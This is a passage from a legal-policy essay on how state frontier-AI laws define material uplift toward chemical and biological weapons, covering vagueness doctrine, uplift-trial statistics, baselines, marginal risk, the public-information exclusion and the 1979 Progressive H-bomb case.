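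California, New York and Illinois can cite the decision to argue that "expert" and "assistance" are ordinary words. But it gives them limited support, because the federal definition concerns where the advice comes from and the state phrase concerns how good it is. A lawyer knows whether she is teaching law, whereas specialists may disagree about whether a model's answers are expert-level. If a court borrowed the federal definition to solve this problem, a correct answer to an undergraduate chemistry question would qualify, since it derives from scientific knowledge. The exclusion for public information might then be the main limit on the law's scope.

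The two laws also differ in what the defendant knows about the recipient. The government publishes a list of terrorist organizations, and the plaintiffs had named the ones they wanted to help. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to predict how it will help strangers. The laws also use the word "material" differently. In the terrorism statute, it is part of a label for many kinds of support, with no minimum amount, whereas a court applying "materially contribute" would have to judge the size of the contribution.

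A particular developer could still lose under Roberts's method. Suppose a company reports that its model answers practical virology questions better than most virologists, and that it considers this a serious weapons risk. The company would struggle to persuade a judge that it could not tell whether the assistance was expert-level, even if that phrase might be unclear when applied to a weaker model.

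### The objections so far

Critics of SB 1047 mixed complaints that its duties were unclear with complaints that they were too heavy. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, objected in 2024 that an early version could make developers liable for damage other people did with their models, which no developer could guarantee to prevent. He was mainly objecting to how far liability reached. Early drafts required "reasonable assurance" of safety. In August 2024 the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replaced this with "reasonable care", which he defended as a term that centuries of common law had defined. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month on other grounds, chiefly that it focused on the largest models regardless of where people used them.

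The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar weakness. It required a developer's safety protocol to "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm but gave no standard for what was appropriate. A company that trusted the attorney general could welcome the flexibility, while one that did not could fear being penalized under a standard it could not predict. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, attacked the bill mainly as a burden on the state's start-ups, although the bill would have covered only a handful of the largest developers.

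Defenders of such wording can point out that courts have enforced "reasonable", "material" and "substantial" for generations. Holmes in *Nash* upheld criminal liability for undue restraints of trade, and in securities law the Supreme Court has told judges to decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude (*Basic v. Levinson*, 1988). But a familiar word can still be too vague. In the grocery case, "unreasonable" was too vague when applied to the price of sugar, although it had worked for restraints of trade, where courts could consult a body of common law. Courts do not yet have a comparable body of decisions on uplift.

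The companies' own usage might give the wording a clear enough meaning. In *Flipside* the justices rejected the objection that the village had not explained "roach clip", because the term had a clear meaning in the drug paraphernalia trade and the shop could easily have looked it up. AI developers have used the disputed terms for some time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon's threshold in May 2025, four months before California enacted SB 53, was "expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift". The threshold also specified the actor, a non-expert, and the baseline, other publicly available research or tools. Microsoft distinguished "some assistance" from "meaningful uplift" and assigned them to different risk levels. This usage would make it awkward for either company to argue in court that the terms cannot be understood.

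A developer's lawyer could also use the same document for the defense. The Frontier Model Forum warns in it that the "inherent subjectivity" of "significant" may make it hard to compare safety benchmarks between companies. A roach clip was a known object in its trade, but the Forum, a trade association, has written that its members lack a shared measure of significant uplift. The companies' part in choosing the words is therefore good evidence that they knew what kind of thing the law was about, but weaker evidence that they knew how much uplift was allowed.

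### The lawsuits that have been filed

No developer appears to have brought a vagueness suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), has argued that two other state laws are vague.

The first is AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025. In January it asked for an injunction, arguing that the law was too vague and forced it to share valuable data without compensation (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face and treats trade secrets and compelled speech as the central issues. The trial court refused the injunction, and by mid-2026 the case was before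 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The speech claim matters more to the frontier laws than the vagueness claim does. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling could affect the transparency duties in all three. Such a ruling could also revive vagueness arguments, because *Flipside* calls for a stricter vagueness test when a law interferes with free speech. A threshold clear enough for an ordinary business regulation might then be too vague for a law that compels a company to speak.

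In April 2026 xAI sued over a Colorado law, SB 24-205, which requires reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports the claim that the law does not define terms including "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and leaves them to the attorney general's later rules. Either side could use those rules in its argument, because the justices in *Flipside* thought regulations would often clarify an uncertain business law, while *Grayned* condemned laws that hand basic policy choices to the people enforcing them. New York would face the same dispute if its AI office tried to define material contribution by regulation. Explaining how to measure it would look like clarification, but choosing whether novices or state weapons programs count would look more like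 making the law.

### Legal certainty in the European Union

EU law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable enough for people to know their obligations, and which applies more strictly to rules that carry penalties. European judges also tolerate broad wording, especially for professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that French law reserved for pharmacies. The legal definition of a medicine was general, and French courts had disagreed about some products, but the judges reasoned that a professional could take legal advice and should be careful about the risks of his trade. The EU's Court of Justice has adopted this reasoning for company fines.

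A large AI developer would therefore have trouble persuading European judges to strike down "systemic risk" merely because the term is broad. The judges are more likely to interpret the term, and the European Commission can issue guidance in the meantime. Companies that signed the Code of Practice will also have written much of the detail themselves. A company that refused to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has less detailed wording to rely on and can more plausibly argue that it could not foresee a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

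## Choosing whose ability counts and how the gain is measured

Drafters could remove much of the vagueness by specifying whose ability counts. The usual candidates are untrained novices, people with some knowledge of biology, experts, and well-resourced teams. The choice matters because the same model can help each group by a very different amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes five steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. A novice with a 25% chance at each step succeeds overall about 0.1% of the time (0.25^5). A trained person with a 63% chance at each step succeeds about 10% of the time (0.63^5). If a model raises each person's chance at one step to 95%, the novice's overall chance rises to about 0.4% and the trained person's to about 15%. The novice gains far more in proportion but still nearly always fails.

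The case for watching novices depends on how many of them there are. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about giving expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". It also notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This could reassure us about experts, since most of them evidently don't want to attack anyone. It also supports Amodei's worry, because a model that gives skill to the few people who do want to attack would remove an important protection.

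The case for watching trained people is that they need less help. If models keep improving, someone who lacks one skill will probably become dangerous before someone who lacks five, so a developer who tests only novices may discover the danger late. People with some training in biology, such as undergraduates, are in between. They far outnumber experts and are better than novices at following a technical answer and noticing when it is wrong.

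Well-resourced teams are the rarest and need the least help with known weapons, but they could do the most damage with a new one. Expertise in one part of the work doesn't guarantee competence in the rest. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin, a nerve agent, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than it might have because the cult had not worked out how to release it effectively. A threshold that describes the actor only by academic degree would not account for such gaps.

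### Whom the companies have named

The companies agree that low-skilled people matter, but they draw the boundary in different places. A recent biology graduate fits Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. The same graduate would not count as a non-expert in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The study set a minimum and maximum level of training for each kind of weapon. For biology, it required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but excluded anyone who had completed a major or minor in the life sciences.

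Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still describes the actor by resources, so its threshold could include a highly skilled virologist with no money. Its cyber threshold doesn't specify an actor. Microsoft's thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in May 2025, varied the actor by risk level. For a known weapon, a model was medium risk if it gave some assistance to an expert, high risk if it gave meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person, and critical risk if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person.

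A company can also change which actor its threshold covers. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs". By May 2026 its threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, referred to a well-resourced team instead.

The state laws don't specify whose ability counts, so the companies' choices may decide what the states can enforce. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. For chemical and biological weapons, the middle tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" wording about novices, and the top tier repeats its "Critical" wording about experts. The bottom tier includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", so OpenAI could argue that a model belonged there if it raised trained people's chance of making a known weapon from 10% to 15%. For cyberattacks, the middle tier names small organizations.

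Even when a company specifies whose ability counts, it may not test those people. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated evaluations and no uplift trials. The model scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, while experts had averaged 0.221. That is strong evidence of the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much a science graduate could do with the answers. Anthropic had less need to find out because it was already treating the model as having reached CB-1 and applying the matching safeguards. A state trying to prove that the model had crossed that threshold could not simply treat it as having done so.

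### Hypothetical people in court

Courts often judge cases by imagining a person, such as the reasonable person in negligence cases. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer's badly built hayrick caught fire and burned down his neighbor's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment, but the court refused to let liability vary with each defendant's intelligence and held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

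The reasonable person test is a poor template for an uplift threshold because it concerns how careful someone should be, which jurors can usually judge from experience. An uplift threshold requires an estimate of what someone can do, and most jurors have little idea how often a biology student could complete a difficult laboratory task. The test would be more useful for deciding whether a developer took enough care before releasing an AI model.

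Patent law has a closer equivalent. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means the relevant field. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court treated that person's level of skill as a question of fact. Judges look at the education of workers in the field, the problems they face, earlier solutions, the pace of innovation and the sophistication of the technology. Each side's expert witness typically proposes a skill level, such as a chemistry degree and three years of experience.

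The choice of whose ability counts can decide a case. *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007) concerned a patent on treating ear infections with antibiotic drops. The trial judge asked whether the invention would have been obvious to a pediatrician or general practitioner, and upheld the patent. The appeals court noted that the inventors were specialists, asked whether the invention would have been obvious to someone with expertise in ear treatments and drug formulation, and held that it would have been.

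A patent must also describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Courts therefore already decide whether written instructions would let someone with a given level of skill carry out biological work. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court invalidated claims to a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies because Amgen's instructions for finding most of them amounted to "little more than two research assignments". But under this rule courts decide only whether the person can succeed with the instructions, while an uplift test also requires them to establish what the person could have done without the instructions.

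Legislatures could copy the way courts establish skill, with two changes. Patent judges can learn about ordinary chemists from the thousands who work in the field, but there is no comparable population of bioweapon makers, so a court would have little evidence about the "ordinary attacker". The legislature should therefore choose the actor as a matter of policy. A court could then decide whether the participants in an uplift trial fit the description. Gupta and colleagues did something similar when they vetted more than 2,000 registrants by hand against their floors and ceilings, and were left with 527 usable participants.

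The other change is to patent law's presumption that the skilled person knows all the relevant published work, even though no real person does. If an uplift statute copied this presumption, it would exclude most uplift by definition, because much of what a model gives a novice is published knowledge that the novice would not have found or understood.

### A ratio, a difference and a number of attempts

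Once the statute names the actor, the gain can be written formally. Let p₀ be the probability that this person succeeds without the model, p₁ the probability with it, and N the number of attempts:

- risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- expected extra successes = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a slightly more general ratio, U, which is assisted performance divided by unaided performance. Performance can be a success rate, a speed or a quality score.

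There is a good argument for using a ratio when researchers can test only one step of an attack. In the five-step example, the model multiplied the novice's chance of completing both the tested step and the whole attack by 3.8 (95 ÷ 25). The risk difference was 70 percentage points on the tested step but only about 0.3 points for the whole attack. The ratio carries over only if the novice's chances at the other steps stay the same.

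The argument is weaker for quality scores, which produced most of the ratios in Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier studies. If experts score plans from 0 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. If they number the same scale from 1 to 11, the average for the same plans rises from 3 to 5 and U falls to 1.67. A court should therefore be wary of a ratio between scores unless zero on the scale means no ability.

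Ranking models by the ratio between true success rates can still give the wrong order. Suppose Model A helps only novices, because trained people already know what it explains, while Model B solves an advanced problem that novices never reach. The numbers are again invented.

| | Model A (novices) | Model B (trained people) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 10 |
| Success without the model | 0.1% | 10% |
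| Success with the model | 0.4% | 15% |
| Risk ratio | 4 | 1.5 |
| Risk difference | 0.3 points | 5 points |
| Expected extra successes | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A statute with a risk-ratio threshold of 3 would cover Model A but not Model B, even though Model B leads to more successful attacks. A threshold of 5, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, would cover neither.

Replacing the ratio with a difference would rank these two models correctly, but partly by luck, because the ranking depends on how many novices make an attempt. If 200 did instead of 100, Model A would add 0.6 expected successes and overtake Model B, even with the same trial results. The two models are level at about 167 novice attempts. Model A might itself cause the extra attempts by convincing people that an attack is feasible, in which case expected successes among novices would rise by 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8. Even then, Model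 B could be more dangerous if trained attackers kill more people than novices do when they succeed.

A difference also needs a sensible minimum. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. On an 11-point quality scale the minimum gain is one point, which seems reasonable. On a scale of 0% to 100% it is 10 percentage points, so neither Model A nor Model B would qualify. If those percentages were real success rates, a model could cause nine additional mass-casualty attacks per hundred attempts and still fall below the minimum. The rule makes more sense for experts' opinions of written plans, which are what the researchers measured.

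Google DeepMind's expected-harm threshold would in principle rank the models correctly, but only if someone could estimate the number and severity of attempts. A legislature that doesn't want courts to decide how many would-be attackers there are could set separate thresholds for novices and trained people, each based on an assumed number of attempts by that group. In any case, it should require developers to report p₀ and p₁ for each group, because readers can calculate the ratio and the difference from those figures but can't recover either figure from the ratio alone.

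### When nobody succeeds without the model

Ratios are least reliable for novices, the group most thresholds refer to, because novices may never complete a hard task unaided. U is then infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 considers uplift to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons". If the law defined the actor this way, p₀ would be zero by definition, and any success with AI would make the ratio infinite.

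When the success rate without the model is zero, the ratio U also doesn't show the size of the gain, since it is infinite whether the model raises success to 1% or to 90%. The risk difference is 1 percentage point in the first case and 90 in the second.

A trial also can't show that a success rate is exactly zero. Suppose none of 100 novices succeed without the model and 4 of 100 succeed with it. The true rate without the model could still be as high as about 3%. If the true rates were 3% and 4%, the ratio between them would be about 1.33.

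Statisticians often avoid dividing by zero by adding a small amount to each count. Adding half a success and half a failure to each group gives a ratio of 9, while adding a tenth of each gives 41. Both choices are honest, but a company's liability should not depend on which one a statistician makes. The flag for an infinite ratio is more useful as a reason to require a larger trial or closer review. Any penalty should depend on the risk difference and how uncertain it is.

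## Choosing the baseline: internet-only access and its rivals

The success rate without the model, p₀, depends on what else the comparison group may use. In the invented trial described earlier, 8 of 100 novices succeeded with a new model and 4 of 100 with the web alone. The comparisons below set the same 8% against invented success rates for groups with other resources.

| What the comparison novices may use | Their success rate | Risk ratio for the new model |
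|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 2% | 4 |
| The web without AI | 4% | 2 |
| The web with AI summaries in search results | 5% | 1.6 |
| The best open-weight model | 7% | 1.14 |
| The best rival model | 8% | 1 |
| A human expert | 20% | 0.4 |

If the legal threshold were a risk ratio of 1.5, the new model would exceed it in the first three rows and fall short in the rest.

### What each comparison measures

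Hardly anyone proposes textbooks alone, because any attacker can also search the web.

Comparing people who use AI with people who search the web without it shows how much language models have added to ordinary research. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for this comparison and define uplift relative to public documents, search engines and commodity software. OpenAI uses a similar baseline, the tools available in 2021. Researchers who make this comparison now have to keep the control group from using AI, as one biological trial did by blocking AI tools.

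The web as people now use it is a more realistic baseline, but testing against it partly compares one language model with another. Transformer counts the AI overviews in web searches, which run on Google's Gemini, as language models. Google could therefore raise the baseline for its next model by putting a stronger model into its search engine.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and those copies survive even if the developer withdraws it. Comparing a new model with open-weight models therefore shows how much it adds to the help that is permanently available. A company can still restrict or withdraw a closed model, because people use it only through the company's own service. A closed rival with effective safeguards may also give an attacker very little help, so a baseline of rival models has to specify whether the safeguards are on.

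A human expert is the most demanding comparison. Few attackers can find an expert willing to help them, so the table's ratio of 0.4 is less reassuring than it looks. An expert therefore works better as a level that a model might reach, as in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, than as the baseline.

### Marginal risk

The case for comparing a model with its rivals comes largely from a debate about open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the extra risk to society compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another stated reference point. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then the risk and defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond,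 and states the assumptions.

Marginal risk differs from uplift because it takes defenses into account. A model that helps a scammer write more convincing emails provides uplift, but the marginal risk is small if spam filters catch the new emails as often as the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that those six studies were not enough to show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were flawed. They also warned that their method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

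The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the idea in a July 2024 report on open weights. As NTIA's *Background* chapter explains, a risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
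- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already widely available.

An open model that doubled novices' success compared with web access alone would fail the first condition if closed models doubled it too. This comparison made sense for NTIA, which had to advise on whether open models needed special restrictions, but it makes less sense for deciding whether a model is dangerous. NTIA itself cautioned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

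Most organizations that wrote to NTIA supported a marginal analysis, but their baselines differed. Meta wanted to compare models with both older technologies and closed models. GitHub, which hosts software code, added books and internet search. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also wanted to count smaller models that would be hard to control. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed a comparison with "preexisting technologies", which usually makes a model's contribution look larger than a comparison with other models would.

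NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights. The agency admitted that even if it could predict a model's performance perfectly, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also said that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

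Since then, the claim that language models merely repeat what a search engine can find has become harder to defend. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesized answer and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) still use conventional tools as the baseline, but they also want regulators to review models with kinds of capability that earlier generations lacked. Meanwhile, OpenAI added a clause on the comparison with rivals to its company policy in 2025.

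### How a moving baseline drifts

Suppose developers release ten models in succession, each 1.15 times as helpful to a novice as the last. The law requires safeguards if a model is at least 1.5 times as helpful as its predecessor. None of the ten ever triggers the requirement, but by the tenth the novice's chance of success has multiplied:

1.15^10 ≈ 4.05

A novice who began with a 2% chance of success now has about an 8% chance. The third model would already have crossed the threshold if uplift were measured from the starting point, since the novice's chance was by then 1.52 times the original.

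The same thing happens if each company compares its model with the best one on the market, since every release becomes part of the next company's baseline. A company whose new model is 1.6 times as helpful as its last one could also exploit the rule by releasing an intermediate version first, so that each release is only about 1.26 times as helpful as the one before.

A regulator could keep comparing each model with the previous one and multiply the ratios. This would be cheaper than repeating a trial against old tools, but the errors would multiply too. If each of the ten trials underestimated the ratio by 5%, the regulator would calculate a total gain of 2.4 instead of 4.05.

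Comparing new models only with open-weight ones slows the baseline's upward drift but doesn't stop it. One careless open-weight release would permanently raise the baseline for everyone, including the company responsible, which could then release its next model more easily.

### Blaming one developer for help available everywhere

A frozen baseline prevents drift, but it can be unfair to a single developer. In the table, the new model doubles novices' chances of success compared with the AI-free web but adds nothing compared with the best rival. If its developer withheld it, attackers could use the rival and succeed just as often, so a law that penalized the developer would prevent no attacks.

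A developer's objection that a rival's model would have given the same help depends on that help being available in practice. The objection also excuses too much if every developer can use it. Suppose five companies sell equally helpful models. Under a baseline that includes rival models, each company could truthfully point to the other four, so none would be responsible for help that all five provide.

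How much the unfairness matters depends on what the law does once a model crosses the threshold. If every developer above the threshold has to publish its tests and maintain safeguards, no developer is being blamed for a competitor's product, and an AI-free baseline is reasonable. The unfairness matters much more when a victim seeks damages from one company, because the court then has to decide what that company's model contributed. The victim's claim is harder to make if the attacker could have switched to another chatbot in a minute. A legislature could sensibly use the AI-free baseline for requiring precautions, and a baseline that includes the other tools available to the attacker for awarding damages.

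### A clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines a frozen baseline with a moving one. The company measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, so a competitor's release can't stop a model from reaching the High threshold. But it can affect the safeguards that follow. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must then:

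- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, had a similar footnote. In it, Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor's model already posed a serious risk, its own model would add little risk.

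Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the OpenAI clause when it appeared. One weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. If another competitor then releases one rated 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. Each reduction might add little to the overall risk at the time, just as each of the ten models added little to the one before. The condition on overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI always measured the increase from the original level, which the clause doesn't require.

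It is also unclear how much the clause matters in California, where OpenAI's designated framework is the Frontier Governance Framework. In that document, OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If OpenAI relied on the clause to weaken a safeguard, the attorney general would need to check whether the Frontier Governance Framework still required that safeguard. The clause may also change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

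### The exclusion for public information

The states' shared definition of catastrophic risk includes its own partial baseline. The California text, in AGORA's copy, excludes risk from information that the public can already access "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model".

The last phrase prevents a developer from arguing that a competitor's chatbot, an open-weight model or an AI summary in search results would have given the same answer. The legislature thus accepted the marginal-risk argument for web search but rejected it for rival models.

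The resulting baseline excludes foundation models but not all AI. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, probably doesn't fit that definition, so a developer could cite its public database as a source.

The baseline also changes over time, because the exclusion has no cutoff date. Every new scientific paper adds to what is publicly accessible, and AI-written text may too. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, a developer could call the forum the source, while the state would say the source is still the chatbot. The state's reading better serves the purpose of the phrase, but it would be difficult to apply to a page whose author nobody can identify.

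The exclusion covers only information. An AI agent that orders supplies or operates equipment does more than supply information, even if every fact it relies on is public. An agent that runs specialized biology software and explains the results may also produce information that no public source contains.

### When an answer is "substantially similar"

The exclusion clearly covers a model that paraphrases an encyclopedia article. The case is less clear when the relevant facts are scattered across a dozen papers and the model selects the useful ones, resolves their contradictions and puts everything in order.

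The developer would argue that each fact was already public and that the model only saved the user some reading. The developer could add that a court should not interpret the exclusion narrowly, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the amendments that reduced the bill's scope to address opponents' concerns.

The state could answer that lawmakers excluded only information that is publicly available in a similar form, rather than all publicly available information. The definition also treats "expert-level assistance" with a weapon as a danger, and much of what an expert provides is published knowledge, selected and explained. If a synthesis always counted as similar to its scattered sources, the definition would cover little expert-level assistance. The state's reading is better, but it raises an old problem about compiled information,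 which an American court faced in 1979 over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

A tailored answer is further from its sources, because the model works out which general principle applies to the particular situation the user describes. That answer may not appear on any public page, even if many pages contain the principle. The developer's best counterexample would be a public forum where specialists answer strangers' questions, since it also offers tailored help without a foundation model. But the developer would have to show that people there would answer questions of this kind.

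When a model helps with troubleshooting, the result may depend on whether the court compares single replies or the whole conversation. If 36 of 40 short replies closely match something on the web, most of them fall within the exclusion when taken one at a time. But the user also benefits from getting the right reply when it is needed, after the model has diagnosed what went wrong, and no website offers that sequence. The definition refers to a model "providing expert-level assistance", which suggests looking at the help as a whole.

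Even then, the exclusion removes only the risk that comes from public information. Suppose a novice would succeed 4% of the time with the web alone, 5% with the 36 matching replies, and 8% with all 40. The exclusion would arguably cover 1 point of the gain and leave 3. To measure that split, researchers would need a third group that received only the matching replies.

An ordinary uplift trial with an internet-only arm can still provide useful evidence. Both groups can reach the same public information, so they should do about equally well if that information is available in a form as usable as the model's answers. A large gap suggests that the model's selection and explanation mattered, but it doesn't prove that the public form was different. A complete public guide may have existed that most of the internet group never found. The model would then have given real uplift, but the exclusion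 would still apply, because its wording concerns whether information is accessible, not whether a novice is likely to find it.

### Who has to show it

The definition doesn't state who must prove that information is publicly accessible in a similar form. American courts generally place the burden on whoever claims an exception. In *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948), for instance, the Supreme Court required a salt company to justify its price discounts under an exception to the law against price discrimination. California's attorney general would cite that rule. The developer would reply that the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state must rule it out to prove such a risk.

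The attorney general has the stronger practical argument. To rule out the exclusion completely, the state would have to show that nothing similar is publicly available, while the developer needs to produce only one source. A court could require the developer to identify the source and the state to prove that it is materially different. The comparison would probably have to happen under seal, because a public filing that identified the best available guide to a weapon would help attackers.

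Before an attack, the only transcripts available to compare with public sources may be from the developer's own tests. If the developer has kept only the scores, neither side can show how closely the answers resembled those sources. A legislature that keeps this exclusion should require developers to retain the transcripts and to name any public source they rely on to discount a risk.

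## Weapons information compiled from public sources: United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had never had access to classified weapons documents. The case is the closest American precedent for the argument that an AI model's answer can be dangerous even if most of the facts in it are public.

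The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months visiting weapons plants, interviewing employees and piecing together a design. He and the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, wanted to show that government secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. In February 1979 the magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant part of the draft was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

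### How a private writer could create a secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so a private person can create restricted data by working something out. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The Act makes it a crime to disclose restricted data with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, and the text on govinfo gives a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A second offense requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose. The government relied on the second offense and on a provision that lets courts issue injunctions against violations.

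The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find the same information. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that a competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article. The government answered that some of Morland's material had never appeared in public. It also claimed that public information can become secret when someone compiles it, if the result threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country.

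On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He found that Morland's article contained nonpublic concepts vital to the bomb, so he did not have to decide whether a compilation of purely public facts could be secret. But he added that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed skill to recognize what was relevant and to ask the right questions.

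Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he worried that a medium-sized country could use it as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He cited a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked a basic point about nuclear chain reactions, which no other physicist noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed.

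Warren then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance (a prior restraint), and Warren believed he was the first American judge to do so in this way. He had first offered the two sides mediation. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) that the magazine's lawyer said the editors would not compromise their rights.

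### The documents on the library shelf

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction. A researcher had found two government reports on bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Newspapers and magazines had also begun to discuss the concepts.

In June Warren refused, ruling that the reports had not entered the public domain because the government had declassified them by mistake and removed them as soon as it noticed. He couldn't tell whether foreign scientists had read them in the meantime. The press articles were public, but he found them speculative and vague. He saw a marked difference between identifying the three necessary concepts and mentioning many concepts that might or might not matter.

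This argument could help a state answer a developer's claim that a model only repeats public information. A reader who finds thirty suggestions online, three of them correct, still has to work out which three. A model that identifies them gives the reader information that none of the thirty pages contained. The ruling about the library is less useful because it depended on whether the government had officially disclosed its secrets. SB 53 and its counterparts exclude information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, and a report on an open library shelf is accessible even if a clerk put it there by accident.

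### Why the decision binds nobody

On 16 September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about hydrogen bomb design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The Justice Department stopped trying to block publication the next day, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The editor of *The Progressive* put the magazine's legal costs at $150,000. The magazine ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

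The appeal ended without a ruling. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), reads only "dismissed". A trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and this one came at a preliminary stage, when the government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Parker's 2009 encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, nonetheless describes the opinion as a continuing precedent for classification decisions, which is true only in the sense that later judges may find Warren's reasoning persuasive.

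The lawsuit also helped to spread the information. In April, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, complained that official affidavits had confirmed Morland's design as substantially correct, which readers could not otherwise have known. Morland later published corrections that drew on documents uncovered during the case. A state that sues over an AI model's answers would face the same problem, because attackers could learn which answers to trust from a complaint that identifies the dangerous ones.

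### A compilation of criminal records

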